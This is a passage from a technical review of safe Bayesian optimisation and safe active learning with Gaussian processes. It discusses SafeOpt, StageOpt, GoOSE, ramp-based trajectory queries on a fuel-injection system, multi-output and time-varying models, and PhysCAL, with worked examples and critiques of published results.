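$$\beta_n^2 = 2B + 300\,\gamma_n \ln^3(n/\delta)$$

where γ_n is the largest information gain about the function that n measurements could provide. With δ = 0.01 and γ_n as low as 1, β would exceed 300 at the tenth query. Hardly any input would ever pass such a test. The bound on the number of queries t needed for convergence is equally remote from practice:

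$$\frac{t}{\beta_t^2\,\gamma_t} \ge \frac{8}{\ln(1+\tau^{-2})}\cdot\frac{|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here τ is the standard deviation of the noise and |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of grid points in the reachable region for ε = 0. If that region contains 2,500 points, and τ and ε are both 0.1, the right-hand side is above 400,000 even before multiplying by β² and γ. The theorem shows that the method has no built-in flaw that would stop it short of the reachable region, but the bound is too large to help an engineer plan a campaign of 25 measurements.

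Later proofs use a much smaller multiplier, but users usually set β to 2 or 3 by hand, which voids the guarantee and can cause failures. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reports unsafe queries in 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β = 2.

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler optimiser that queries the certified input with the highest upper bound for f. They drew 100 random functions on a 50-by-50 grid and made 100 queries from each of 100 seeds per function. Both methods very rarely sampled unsafe inputs, and SafeOpt came closer to the reachable maximum on average. The simpler method sometimes got stuck because it skipped certified inputs near the boundary that had poor values, even when querying them would have led to a better region. SafeOpt's expanders helped most in these cases. On recorded muscle responses of rats to spinal stimulation,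 however, both methods explored a large part of the reachable set.

### Quadrotors without a Lipschitz constant

An engineer tuning a flying robot rarely knows the Lipschitz constant L. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) therefore dropped L and classified an input as safe when the GP's lower bound alone was at least zero. The inputs that pass this test form the estimated safe set used in the rest of safe active learning. This set can shrink as well as grow, because the algorithm no longer keeps the best bounds from earlier rounds.

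Without L, the algorithm tests whether a certified input x is an expander by updating the GP as if a noise-free measurement of g at x had returned the upper bound u(x). If any new input then passes the safety test, x is an expander.

The one-observation example, with g(0) = 2 and β = 2, shows how optimistic the test is. The certified interval ends at x = 0.83, where the upper bound is 2.83. Measuring that value there would extend the interval to 1.93, while measuring the predicted value would extend it only to 1.37. An input at 0.4 also passes, since measuring its upper bound of 2.62 would extend the interval to 1.69. SafeOpt selects 0.83 because g is more uncertain there than at 0.4.

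Running this test on every certified input takes a lot of computation, because each input needs its own updated GP. The team's software checks only inputs that are more uncertain than every potential maximiser. It goes from most to least uncertain and stops at the first expander it finds.

The experiment tuned two gains of the controller that moves a small commercial quadrotor one metre sideways. A controller was unsafe if its cost was more than about 95% of the initial controller's, a threshold that left some room because the initial controller was poor. The grid of 10,000 gain combinations included some that would certainly cause a crash. In 30 flights the algorithm evaluated no unsafe combination and found a controller with a fast, smooth response. It first tried a few combinations very close to the starting gains, then widely spaced ones that extended the safe set, and finally searched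 finely around the maximum. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have begun with one of the unstable controllers, where the GP was most uncertain.

This was a single run with kernel parameters that the team chose beforehand and kept fixed. They deliberately made both length scales short, setting them to 0.05 on a domain 0.7 wide. This caution probably contributed as much as the algorithm to the absence of failures.

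The follow-up, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), allows any number of safety functions separate from f. It also shows that without L, the queries remain safe with high probability for a suitable β, but the proof that the algorithm explores the whole reachable region no longer holds.

One of their experiments shows why separate safety functions matter. For a more complex controller, they first defined safety by tracking error alone. The algorithm moved towards aggressive settings that tracked well in theory but amplified sensor noise. The team stopped the experiment after a serious crash. The confidence bounds may have been sound, but the safety function did not measure this danger. When the team added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on angular velocity, the algorithm stopped before violating it. In later flights around a circle, they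 used results at one speed to certify controllers at slightly higher speeds, and safely increased the speed from 1 to 1.8 metres per second.

With several functions, this version queries the expander or maximiser where any of them, including f, is most uncertain. Berkenkamp and colleagues object that choosing the most uncertain point in the whole safe set, as Schreiter and colleagues did, wastes experiments on learning the entire function. This objection applies only if the goal is to optimise f rather than to learn it.

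A learner could adapt their rule by comparing σ_f over the whole safe set with σ_g at the expanders, but this gives expansion little weight. In the earlier case where f varies ten times as fast as g, σ_f is nearly 1 at both 0.4 and 0.83, while σ_g at 0.83 is only 0.71. The comparison therefore depends on f alone, and the rule again scores the interior and the edge almost equally. The team suggests dividing each uncertainty by its prior standard deviation when the functions have different scales, but both prior standard deviations are already 1 here, so dividing would change nothing.

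SafeOpt with separate safety functions is still used. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies it to tuning communication networks, where expanding the safe set means trying settings that may reduce coverage.

### Expanding first with StageOpt

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) describes StageOpt, which avoids comparing the two kinds of uncertainty. Its first stage only expands the safe region, each time querying the expander where a safety function is most uncertain. When the intervals at all expanders are narrower than ε, or a fixed number of queries has run out, it switches to an ordinary optimiser confined to the certified region.

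The separation helps when f and g have different units, such as gripping force and temperature, because no one has to weigh uncertainty in newtons against uncertainty in degrees. It also helps when f and g need different measurements. In a clinical trial, researchers could ask patients only about comfort in the first stage and measure the treatment's effect later.

The simulations used a 25-by-25 grid and 100 queries per run. The first stage ended when the safe region had not grown for 10 queries, or after 80 queries at the latest. StageOpt enlarged the safe region at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good inputs sooner, although the two performed similarly in the simplest setting. The safety functions had a tenth of the amplitude of f, which probably favoured StageOpt, since an algorithm that compares raw uncertainties would mostly respond to uncertainty about f. The simulations also included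 an optimiser that weights its score by the probability of safety, with a permitted risk of 0.001 per query to match the others' overall guarantee. Under that limit it explored so cautiously that it never found the best input.

The clinical test involved one patient paralyzed in all four limbs and 564 trials of spinal stimulation over ten weeks. StageOpt chose no unsafe stimulation pattern. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that it had covered the whole safe region, and after about 400 its patterns gave better grip than their own best choice. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues assumed in their model that the patient's response did not change over the ten weeks, which they acknowledge is doubtful during rehabilitation.

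StageOpt is easy to turn into a method for learning f. The first stage is unchanged, and the second queries the certified input where σ_f is largest. If each experiment measures both functions, the first stage also yields data about f, though mostly at inputs useful for certification.

The drawback is that expansion can use most of the query budget. A cap of 80 queries in 100 corresponds to 20 in a fuel-system campaign of 25, which would leave five for learning f. The same split made the pressure model less accurate in Schillinger's simulations. Stopping expansion earlier leaves more queries for learning f but may leave part of the reachable region without a model, and nobody knows before the campaign how many queries expansion will need. The two-stage pattern still became common. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes expanding first as the typical strategy of earlier work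 on safe exploration, and replaces it with a single weighted objective.

### Expanding on request with GoOSE

An optimiser that expands the safe region first may spend most of its queries certifying inputs that could not be the maximum. GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration) expands the region only when another algorithm selects an input that is not yet certified. Turchetta and colleagues designed it as an add-on, so the other algorithm, which they call the oracle, can be an existing optimiser or active learner that does not account for safety.

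GoOSE keeps an optimistic safe set alongside the certified one. An input belongs to the optimistic set if a chain of steps from certified inputs could reach it, assuming g equals its upper bound minus ε at each step.

1. The oracle proposes an input x* from the optimistic set.
2. If x* is certified, the learner measures f there and returns the result to the oracle.
3. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the uncertified inputs by how useful they would be for reaching x*, for example by the length of the path from each of them to x*.
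4. It takes the highest-ranked target that some certified input could certify in one step, and measures g at the most uncertain of the inputs that could do so.
5. It updates both sets and repeats steps 3 and 4 until x* is either certified or no longer in the optimistic set. In the second case, the oracle has to propose something else.

In the example with L = 2, if the proposal is 1.0, GoOSE measures f there immediately because that input is already certified. An input of 3.2 is not yet certified. With ε = 0.1, the upper bound of 2.0 at input 2.4 puts inputs up to 3.35 in the optimistic set, so GoOSE measures g at 2.4. If the results lower that upper bound to 1.3, the optimistic reach of 2.4 ends at 3.0. Unless another certified input can still reach 3.2, GoOSE excludes it and stops measuring g to try to certify it.

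GoOSE can also certify more inputs from each measurement. SafeOpt extends the certified set by one step per round, whereas GoOSE repeats the certification step until no new input qualifies. If each input in a sequence is enough to certify the next, SafeOpt needs one round per input and GoOSE needs one round for the whole sequence. GoOSE's worst-case bound on the number of safety measurements has the same form as SafeOpt's, but GoOSE approaches it only if the oracle's proposals require exploring the whole reachable region.

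Turchetta and colleagues first tested GoOSE on maximising 40 random functions in one dimension and 10 in two. They set β = 3 and used the GP's own bounds instead of L. Averaged over all queries, GoOSE chose inputs whose values were closer to the best reachable value than SafeOpt and StageOpt did. Its advantage was larger in two dimensions, where the safe region has a longer boundary and more of that boundary is irrelevant to finding the maximum.

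Their other experiments concern a rover that must find a safe path to a given destination. On 800 artificial maps, with sides of 20 to 90 tiles, GoOSE needed 2.5 times fewer measurements than SafeMDP, which explores without regard to the destination. The team then used terrain data from 16 sites on Mars, with four pairs of start and destination at each. They limited the slope to 25 degrees, although the rover can climb 30. This table gives the results as percentages of SafeMDP's, including those of SEO, a 2018 algorithm that tries to keep the cost of exploration low:

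| | SafeMDP | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first safe path | 100% | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the route travelled while exploring | 100% | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computation per step | 100% | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needed the fewest measurements, but SEO required far less travel. SEO is not guaranteed to find a path when one exists. Before the rover set off, the team fitted the kernel parameters for all three algorithms to 1,000 noisy measurements from each map, and an engineer with a new machine would not have such data.

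GoOSE has proved harder to use on hardware. *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021) notes that the original version assumes a known L, needs a fine grid, and has to compute the whole optimistic set, which is slow. GoOSE also doesn't always beat methods that expand the safe region more broadly. In a 2023 comparison on an industrial motion stage, *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* reports better tracking from a grid-free version of SafeOpt than from GoOSE, and attributes the difference to SafeOpt's expanders.

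GoOSE saves queries by leaving irrelevant parts of the safe region uncertified, but every part is relevant to a learner that must predict f everywhere. Suppose the oracle is an active learner that proposes the input with the largest σ_f. That input is usually outside the certified region, where there are no data, so nearly every proposal triggers expansion. GoOSE would then behave much like StageOpt and postpone sampling inside the certified region until it had certified or excluded the inputs outside it. GoOSE would still be useful to an engineer who needs f only in part of the domain, such as the speeds and loads at which an engine normally runs. The oracle would propose only inputs from that part, and GoOSE would certify other inputs only if doing so helped it reach the proposed ones.

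## Experiments that run along a trajectory (2018 to 2024)

The methods described so far treat an experiment as one input with one result. That works when an engineer can set the controls, wait for the system to settle and then measure. But an engine on the road rarely settles. Its rail pressure depends on the current speed and pump setting and on those just before, so the pressure at a given speed can differ depending on whether the engine is speeding up or slowing down.

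A learner cannot query such a system point by point, because the input includes earlier settings and the learner can choose only the next one. To find out what happens at 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) after a sharp acceleration, it has to carry out the acceleration. The system must also stay safe throughout, since a pressure peak along the way causes damage even if the final setting is harmless.

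### Ramps as queries

In their 2018 paper on time-series models, Zimmer and colleagues therefore make each query a short movement of the controls. The input to their GP at time step k lists the current settings and the earlier ones that still matter:

$$x_k = (u_k,\, u_{k-1},\, \dots,\, u_{k-q+1})$$

Here u_k contains the settings of all the controls at step k, and q is the number of steps in the model's input. Engineers call this a nonlinear exogenous structure. With two controls and q = 4, the GP has eight inputs.

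The movement is a ramp, a straight line from the current setting u₀ to an end point η in m equal steps:

$$u_k = u_0 + \frac{k}{m}(\eta - u_0), \qquad k = 1,\dots,m$$

A five-step ramp from 2,000 to 2,500 rpm passes through 2,100, 2,200, 2,300 and 2,400. At the third step the speed inputs are (2,300, 2,200, 2,100, 2,000), and at the first step they include speeds from the previous ramp. The learner chooses only the end point of each ramp, so with two controls it searches a two-dimensional space however long the history is. But with five-step ramps and q = 4, a history contains at most one change of direction, so the data don't include the engine's response to rapid back-and-forth movements. The method also allows other shapes, such as splines.

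The loop is otherwise the same as before. In each round, the learner chooses the end point whose ramp has the highest score among ramps that are safe along their whole length with probability above 1 − α. It runs that ramp, measures f and g at each of the m points, and plans the next ramp from that end point.

Planning becomes harder if the model also takes past outputs as inputs, because the outputs along the planned ramp have not been measured yet. Zimmer and colleagues suggest using the GP's predicted means instead. This ignores the uncertainty about the system's future state, a problem that later work on feedback control addresses.

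### The determinant as a score

Before a ramp, the GP for f predicts its m results jointly, with an m-by-m covariance matrix Σ_f. The score is the determinant of this matrix. It extends the highest-variance rule, because the entropy of m jointly normal values is

$$\tfrac12 \log\big((2\pi e)^m \det \Sigma_f\big)$$

and for m = 1 the determinant is simply the variance.

The determinant accounts for overlap between the points. Suppose there are no data yet, the kernel is a squared exponential with s = ℓ = 1, and a ramp has five points along one dimension. If neighbouring points are one length scale apart, the determinant is 0.09. If they are 0.2 apart, it is about 2 × 10⁻¹², because the five values would be nearly the same. The sum of the variances, another score the paper mentions, is 5 for both ramps. The determinant therefore strongly favours long, fast ramps, which are also the most likely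 to leave the safe region.

With noisy measurements, the determinant is not quite the information gain, which is

$$\tfrac12 \log\det\big(I + \tau^{-2}\Sigma_f\big)$$

The determinant and the information gain can rank ramps differently. Take two ramps with two uncorrelated points each and a noise variance of 0.1. The variances are 1 and 0.01 on the first ramp, and 0.1 and 0.11 on the second. The second ramp has a slightly larger determinant (0.011 against 0.010), but the first would yield considerably more information (1.25 against 0.72). One low-variance point is enough to make a ramp's determinant small.

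### Safety along the whole ramp

The GP for g also gives a joint prediction for the m points, so the learner can require

$$P\big(g(x_1)\ge 0,\ \dots,\ g(x_m)\ge 0\big) > 1-\alpha$$

Checking each point separately would not be enough. Suppose a ramp has five points, each 99% likely to be safe. By the union bound, the chance that any of them is unsafe is at most 5%, so the joint probability is at least 95%. It cannot exceed 99% either, because the whole ramp is never safer than a single one of its points. The correlations determine where it lies in between:

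| Correlation between the five predictions | Probability that the whole ramp is safe |
|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| 0.9 for every pair | 97.8% |
| Complete | 99.0% |

Points on a short ramp are close together and strongly correlated, so treating them as independent would make the learner more cautious than necessary. But the joint probability is an integral that generally has no closed form, so Zimmer and colleagues estimate it by drawing many random versions of g from the GP and counting how many stay at or above zero at all five points.

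The check covers only these points, so the pressure could still exceed the limit between them. A 2020 follow-up by Zimmer and others therefore chooses the spacing adaptively. *Safe Active Learning for Gaussian Differential Equations* (2024) models the system's differential equation with a GP, which allows predictions for any time rather than only at fixed time steps. It also derives a new information score and safety probability for this case.

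### The fuel-injection study

The main test used a high-pressure fuel system with a limit of 18 MPa. The model had seven inputs, namely the engine speed at the current and the three previous steps, and the pump signal at the current step and one and three steps earlier. The safety value was

$$g = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{p-p_{\max}}{\lambda}\right)$$

where λ sets how close to the limit the pressure p must come before g begins to drop. Far below the limit g is almost constant at 1, so pressure measurements there tell the safety model little about how near the boundary is. The learner started with 25 trajectories around a point that an expert had declared safe, and then planned 250 ramps of five points each. The baseline picked end points at random and ran the first ramp that passed the same safety test.

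Over five repetitions, selecting inputs by the determinant criterion reduced the model's error and identified which inputs are safe faster than random selection did. The safety measure is lenient because it counts an input as correctly classified if the predicted mean of g is on the correct side of zero, however uncertain the prediction. The paper gives these results only as box plots. In February 2024 Zimmer and colleagues issued a corrected version that replaces the plots for this study and one of the simulations, citing inconsistencies in the originals.

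The corrected caption for the fuel study prints two values for the permitted failure probability α, 0.5 and 0.8. They appear to be the old value and its correction. With α = 0.8, a ramp qualifies if the model gives it just a 20% chance of being safe. The paper's own safety theorem, which splits the total risk equally among the ramps, would require something very different. For a total risk of 0.05 over 250 ramps, it sets

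$$\alpha = \frac{0.05}{250} = 0.0002$$

This is 4,000 times stricter than 0.8. The learner was also more careful than α suggests, because the prior mean of g was −2 with a standard deviation of 1. An unexplored point therefore had only a 2% chance of counting as safe, and the learner still needed evidence from nearby data before it could query a point there. Even so, the comparison with random selection tests the determinant criterion and hardly tests the guarantee. But in a simulation with two controls, removing the safety constraint led to violations more than 40% of the time.

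The correction also narrows a theorem about learning. If the learner always takes the ramp with the largest determinant, the average determinant over n ramps shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

$$\frac{(\log n)^{d+1}}{n}$$

where d is the number of model inputs. The original version extended this to any other sequence of ramps. The corrected one extends it only to ramps that begin at the same points as the learner's own. The learner picks the best ramp from wherever it happens to be, and a more informative one may start somewhere else.

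Even the corrected result gives little reassurance about a real campaign. With seven inputs, the expression keeps rising until n reaches about 3,000, so it predicts no improvement within 250 ramps. A small determinant also does not mean that predictions are accurate. In the earlier example with closely spaced points, the determinant was around 10⁻¹² before the learner had measured anything.

### Checking strict limits quickly

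A value like α = 0.0002 is also hard to use in practice, because counting random paths works badly when nearly all of them are safe. Estimating a probability near α to within about 10% takes roughly 100/α paths, which is 1,000 for α = 0.1, 100,000 for α = 0.001 and 500,000 for α = 0.0002. The learner has to repeat the estimate for each candidate ramp. The engine settles during these calculations, so the history in the model no longer matches the engine's actual history unless the learner records the pause.

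Tebbe and colleagues avoid sampling the rare event. They rescale the path of g along the ramp to

$$X_t = \frac{\mu_g(t)-g(t)}{\mu_g(t)}$$

which has mean zero and reaches 1 exactly where g falls to zero. This requires the predicted mean μ_g to be positive along the whole ramp, and the method rejects ramps where it is not. The ramp is unsafe if the highest value of X_t, its supremum, is 1 or more. Let M be the median of that supremum and v the largest standard deviation of X_t at any single point. If M is at most 1, a result known as the Borell–TIS inequality gives

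$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le 1-\Phi\left(\frac{1-M}{v}\right)$$

The inequality holds because the supremum of a GP has a tail, above its median, no heavier than that of a normal variable with standard deviation v. Only the median now needs many random paths, and a few hundred locate it well because half of their suprema fall on each side of it.

The result is an upper bound that can be loose. Suppose the predicted mean of g is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.25 at all five points of a ramp. If the points are perfectly correlated, the median is 0 and the bound equals the true risk, 0.00003. If they are independent, the median is 0.28 and the bound is 0.002, about 13 times the true risk of 0.00016. With α = 0.001, the learner would then reject a ramp whose true risk is below the limit. But on a one-dimensional test problem with 50 closely spaced points, the bound was very close to an estimate from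 a million random paths.

The method also adapts the number of paths, starting with 100 and doubling until a confidence interval for the risk lies entirely above or below α. If the budget runs out first, it treats the ramp as unsafe. Tebbe and colleagues favour a version that runs both estimates on the same random paths. Either estimate can accept a ramp, but only direct counting can reject one, because the other estimate is an upper bound and can exceed α even when the true risk is below it.

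They gave each method the same computing time and averaged over ten runs. On a standard two-dimensional test function with α = 0.001, the combined method completed about six times as many ramps as ordinary sampling and halved the error, from 0.35 to 0.17, with an average of 0.3 unsafe points. The fuel system gave a less tidy result:

| α | Method | Ramps completed | Error | Unsafe points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
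| 0.1 | Ordinary sampling | 12.7 | 11.63 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | Combined | 72.7 | 10.83 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | Ordinary sampling | 12.2 | 11.68 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | Combined | 135.9 | 10.85 | 15.0 |
| 0.001 | Ordinary sampling | 12.5 | 11.72 | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | Combined | 134.3 | 10.92 | 10.8 |

At α = 0.001 the combined method ran almost eleven times as many ramps, but this reduced the error by only 7%. Part of the speed-up arises because the baseline used a fixed 3.3 million paths per check on this problem at every value of α, far more than α = 0.1 requires.

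The last column is more troubling because it shows 10.8 unsafe points, whereas a calibrated GP would produce at most 0.13 unsafe ramps on average over 134 ramps at α = 0.001. Making α a hundred times smaller did not reduce the number of unsafe points. The faster check is probably not the cause, because ordinary sampling had a similar number of unsafe points per ramp. Both methods use the same kind of GP, which may model the engine inaccurately. The recovery procedure may also have contributed, because the learner jumps directly back to the initial safe area after a violation, and that jump can itself be unsafe.

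### Several related outputs

Engineers usually want to predict more than one quantity, and some are more expensive to measure than others. Exhaust analysers, for example, need installation and regular cleaning. Li, Rakitsch and Zimmer (2022), in *Safe Active Learning for Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, model related outputs together, so that measuring one of them also improves the predictions for the rest. Each output f_p is a weighted sum of hidden functions h_l that all the outputs share:

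$$f_p(x) = \sum_l W_{pl}\,h_l(x)$$

Each hidden function has its own GP with kernel k_l. The covariance between output p at x and output r at x′ is then

$$\sum_l W_{pl}\,W_{rl}\,k_l(x,x')$$

The learner chooses the input-output pair with the largest predictive variance among those whose input passes the safety test. It then measures that one output, along with g.

Suppose f₁ = h₁ and f₂ = 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂, where both hidden functions have variance 1. An exact measurement of f₁ at some input lowers the variance of f₂ there from 1 to 0.36. Separate GPs would leave it at 1, so the learner might next measure f₂ at that input, even though it could largely have inferred the value. The score doesn't include the price of a measurement, although unequal prices are a main reason for measuring the outputs separately. If one output is much more uncertain than the others, the learner may also query that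 output almost exclusively. Li and colleagues raise this possibility but do not investigate it.

They also average the predictions over 100 plausible sets of kernel parameters instead of using the single best fit, which makes the model less likely to be overconfident when it has little data. The joint model takes more computation than separate ones. With 50 measurements of each of two outputs, it inverts one 100-by-100 matrix instead of two 50-by-50 matrices, which is about four times the work.

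The experiments, each repeated 30 times, required every query to be safe with 95% probability. This table shows how many measurements each method needed to reach a given error, including the starting data:

| Problem | Target error | Joint model, active | Separate models, active | Joint model, random safe inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 outputs | 0.4 | 24 | 38 | 42 |
| Simulation, 4 outputs | 0.6 | 83 | 115 | 101 |
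| Engine emissions, 2 outputs | 1.0 | 54 | 63 | several hundred |

In the simulation with four outputs, random queries with a joint model did better than active learning with separate models, so sharing information between the outputs mattered more than choosing the inputs well. On the engine data, choosing the inputs well mattered much more.

The engine task was to model the hydrocarbons and oxygen in the exhaust while keeping a temperature below a threshold. The GP had 14 inputs, including the relevant history. All methods began with 48 measurements. The joint model reached the target with 6 more, and the separate models with 15. After 107 measurements, the errors were 0.85 for the joint model, 0.93 for the separate models and 1.23 for random selection. Of the joint model's queries, 99.2% were safe, compared with 85.6% without the safety constraint.

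An error of 0.85 is still large, given that the team had scaled each output to a standard deviation of 1. With far more data, their lowest error was 0.65. The experiment also let the learner jump between any two candidates, because they were moments from an existing recording, each stored with its history. On a real engine, the learner would have had to move safely from one to the next, which is the problem ramps are meant to solve.

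### Systems that change over time

Some systems change even when the control settings stay the same. Sensors get dirty, and outdoor equipment behaves differently in summer and winter. The learner can treat time t as an extra input and model f(x, t). However, it can only take measurements at the current time, and older ones become less informative about how the system behaves now.

In *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes*, Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer argue that the highest-variance rule is short-sighted here because it considers only the present. They extend the averaged criterion so that it minimises the average variance over the domain D both now and in the near future. At the current time t, the learner chooses the x that minimises

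$$\int_t^{t+\Delta}\!\!\int_D \sigma_f^2\big(x',t' \mid \text{data and a query at } (x,t)\big)\,dx'\,dt'$$

In the experiments with drift and seasons, the period Δ was ten time steps.

For example, suppose the learner's last exact measurement at an input was five steps ago, and the length scale in time is ten steps. If no other data affect the prediction there, the variance is now 0.22, so the highest-variance rule would probably choose another input. In ten more steps the variance will be 0.89. The new criterion takes this future increase into account, so it may select the input again sooner. For common kernels the double integral has an exact formula, and evaluating it takes time proportional to n² per candidate, as computing the variance does.

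In the first experiment, a two-dimensional function and its safe region swung back and forth with a period of about 12.6 steps. The learner made 100 queries after 8 initial measurements. The new criterion needed 30 steps to reach the median error that the highest-variance rule reached after 50, and more than 99.5% of all queries were safe. The gain over the older criterion, which averages over the present alone, was much smaller. Looking ahead helped in the first 30 steps, but the older criterion did slightly better for much of the rest.

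The second experiment had strong drift: the safe region shrank by about half while the range of the function grew more than 150-fold. Over 500 runs, the new criterion had lower errors than the highest-variance rule at every point of comparison. With each criterion, just over 96% of queries were safe, slightly below the 97.7% required by the safety test.

The third experiment returned to the fuel system, with pressures calculated from a formula. The learner did not plan five-step ramps. It chose every single step, within an ellipse around the current setting, and the criterion averaged the variance over all possible four-step histories instead of over future times. After 250 steps the new criterion had reached the error that the highest-variance rule reached after 1,000. The size of the ellipse strongly affected both safety and learning:

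| Largest step (scaled units) | Safe queries, highest variance | Safe queries, new criterion | Safe test points recognised, highest variance | Safe test points recognised, new criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 97.5% | 99.0% | 18.3% | 38.5% |
| 0.15 | 94.0% | 97.1% | 16.5% | 32.8% |
| 0.20 | 90.3% | 93.3% | 9.2% | 25.6% |

Larger steps made the queries less safe and reduced how much of the safe region the learner could certify. Even in the best case, it recognised fewer than four in ten of the safe test points. These figures also depended on 256 initial measurements in a region known to be safe and on tight priors for the kernel parameters and the mean. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer used tight priors because the learner broke the pressure limit much more often with looser ones.

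The new criterion is not better for every system. When Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer weakened the seasonal effect in the first experiment, the highest-variance rule had the lower error at the two weakest of six settings, including the one with no change. Choosing between the two therefore requires knowing how strongly a system changes, and they found no reliable way to tell. The fitted length scale in time did not correlate well enough with the actual amount of change to serve as an indicator.

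## Adding an expansion term to the acquisition function (2021 to 2025)

StageOpt expands the safe region first and learns f afterwards, so expansion can use up most of the measurements. A learner can pursue both aims with every query if its acquisition function includes an expansion term, which rewards queries likely to enlarge the estimated safe set. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2021) built such a method, PhysCAL, in *Failure-averse Active Learning for Physics-constrained Systems*. They object that Schreiter and colleagues' algorithm chooses every query for its value to f, which can leave the safety model inaccurate.

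PhysCAL scores each permitted input for information about f and for expansion, then queries the input with the best weighted combination of the two scores.

### Strict and loose safe sets

The information score is a version of the averaged criterion, which gives the highest score to the query that most reduces the variance of f across a set of inputs. Ideally that set would be the whole safe region, but its boundary is unknown. The estimated safe set can be used instead, but it's small when the safety requirement is strict.

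Lee and colleagues therefore divide the variance of f over the safe region into the part inside the estimated safe set, which queries can reduce, and the part outside it. They call the second part irreducible because it remains however well the learner knows f inside the set.

The one-observation example shows how large this part can be. Suppose the safe region runs from −2 to 2, g has a length scale of 1 and f has a length scale of 0.1. With β = 2, the learner may query between −0.83 and 0.83, and about 61% of the variance of f lies outside that interval. With β = 3.89, the interval shrinks to between −0.48 and 0.48, and the share outside rises to about 79%.

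"Irreducible" is a little too strong, since a measurement near the edge of the interval also lowers the variance just beyond it. PhysCAL makes use of this by working with two safe sets. The strict set S_n is the usual estimated safe set, with a permitted risk of α per query. The loose set S_n⁺ permits a higher risk, α⁺:

$$S_n^+=\{x:\mu_g(x)-\beta^+\sigma_g(x)>0\},\qquad \beta^+=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha^+),\quad \alpha^+>\alpha$$

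The learner may query only in the strict set S_n, but it gets credit for reducing variance anywhere in the loose set S_n⁺. If σ_f²(s | x) is the variance at s after a measurement at x, the information score is

$$J_f(x)=\int_{S_n^+}\big(\sigma_f^2(s)-\sigma_f^2(s\mid x)\big)\,ds$$

In the example with β = 2, a measurement at 0.83 gives information about f for a short distance on both sides. If only the strict set counted, the score would include the information on just one side, and 0.83 would score about half as much as 0.4. With α⁺ = 0.1, the loose set extends to 1.11, and the two inputs score almost the same. The loose set removes a penalty on queries at the edge without permitting any riskier ones. It shouldn't be too loose, because it would include much of the failure region, where predictions of f are of no use.

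The formulas above correct two slips in the 2021 paper. The paper gives the information score as the variance that remains after the query, but PhysCAL maximises this score, so the printed formula would select the least informative input. The paper also gives the loose set a smaller permitted risk than the strict set, which would make the loose set the smaller of the two. The experiments use the intended order, with α = 0.00005 for the strict set and α⁺ = 0.01 or 0.1 for the loose set.

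### Rewarding points near the safety limit

The expansion score is high where g is probably small but positive and the model is unsure of its value. Lee and colleagues start from a quantity that depends on the unknown g(x):

$$I(x)=\begin{cases}a^2\sigma_g^2(x)-g(x)^2 & \text{if } 0<g(x)<a\,\sigma_g(x)\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The constant a sets the width of the band just inside the safety limit that earns a reward, and it equals 2 in both experiments. (The paper writes it as α, which here denotes a permitted risk.) The expansion score J_g(x) is the expected value of I(x) under the GP for g. If the predicted mean lies d standard deviations inside the limit, so that d = μ_g/σ_g, then

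$$J_g(x)=\sigma_g^2(x)\int_0^{a}(a^2-t^2)\,\varphi(t-d)\,dt$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal. With a = 2, the score is about 1.01σ_g² at two standard deviations inside the limit, 0.25σ_g² at three and 0.03σ_g² at four.

A more uncertain input can score as high as one closer to the safety boundary. An input with σ_g = 1 that is three standard deviations from the boundary scores 0.25, and so does one with σ_g = 0.5 at two standard deviations. Their predicted values of g are 3 and 1, so the score doesn't depend only on the predicted margin.

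PhysCAL can therefore distinguish between inputs that the 2015 criterion rated almost equally, such as 0.4 and 0.83 in the example with β = 2. The expansion score is 0.50 at 0.83, where g has a standard deviation of 0.71 and lies exactly two standard deviations inside the limit. It is only 0.0004 at 0.4, where the model is nearly certain that g is well above zero. Even a small weight on expansion would lead the learner to choose 0.83, at the edge of the safe region.

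The score derives from a criterion that Ranjan, Bingham and Michailidis published in 2008 for tracing a contour of a simulator's output. Their version counts values on both sides of the contour, while PhysCAL counts only those on the safe side. This changes the score little for permitted inputs. At two standard deviations inside the limit, the two-sided version gives 1.10σ_g² and PhysCAL's gives 1.01σ_g².

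Unlike SafeOpt's test for expanders, the expansion score does not check whether a measurement could certify any new input. An uncertain point beside a narrow uncertified strip scores as highly as one beside a large unexplored area. The score is quick to calculate, though, because it needs only the mean and standard deviation at the candidate, and it requires no Lipschitz constant.

### Combining the two scores

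The scores have different units, so PhysCAL rescales each before adding them. On a grid of candidates, it subtracts the lowest value in the strict set and divides by the range, so that each score runs from 0 to 1. When a full search would take too long, Lee and colleagues suggest dividing by theoretical upper bounds instead. The bound for the information score is the total variance of f over the loose set, and the bound for the expansion score is a² times the largest σ_g² in the strict set.

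Rescaling by the upper bounds works badly when the safety requirement is very strict. At β = 3.89, every permitted input lies at least 3.89 standard deviations inside the limit, so its expansion score is at most 0.037σ_g². The bound is 4σ_g², so the rescaled score never exceeds 0.01 and expansion hardly affects the choice unless its weight is close to 1. Rescaling by the observed range avoids this, but it stretches even negligible differences to the full range, so the learner continues to favour expansion when there is little left to gain from it.

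The combined score uses a weight w between 0 and 1 and an exponent p:

$$J(x)=\Big((1-w)\,\bar J_f(x)^p+w\,\bar J_g(x)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The bars denote rescaled scores. With p = 1 this is an ordinary weighted average. Consider three candidates:

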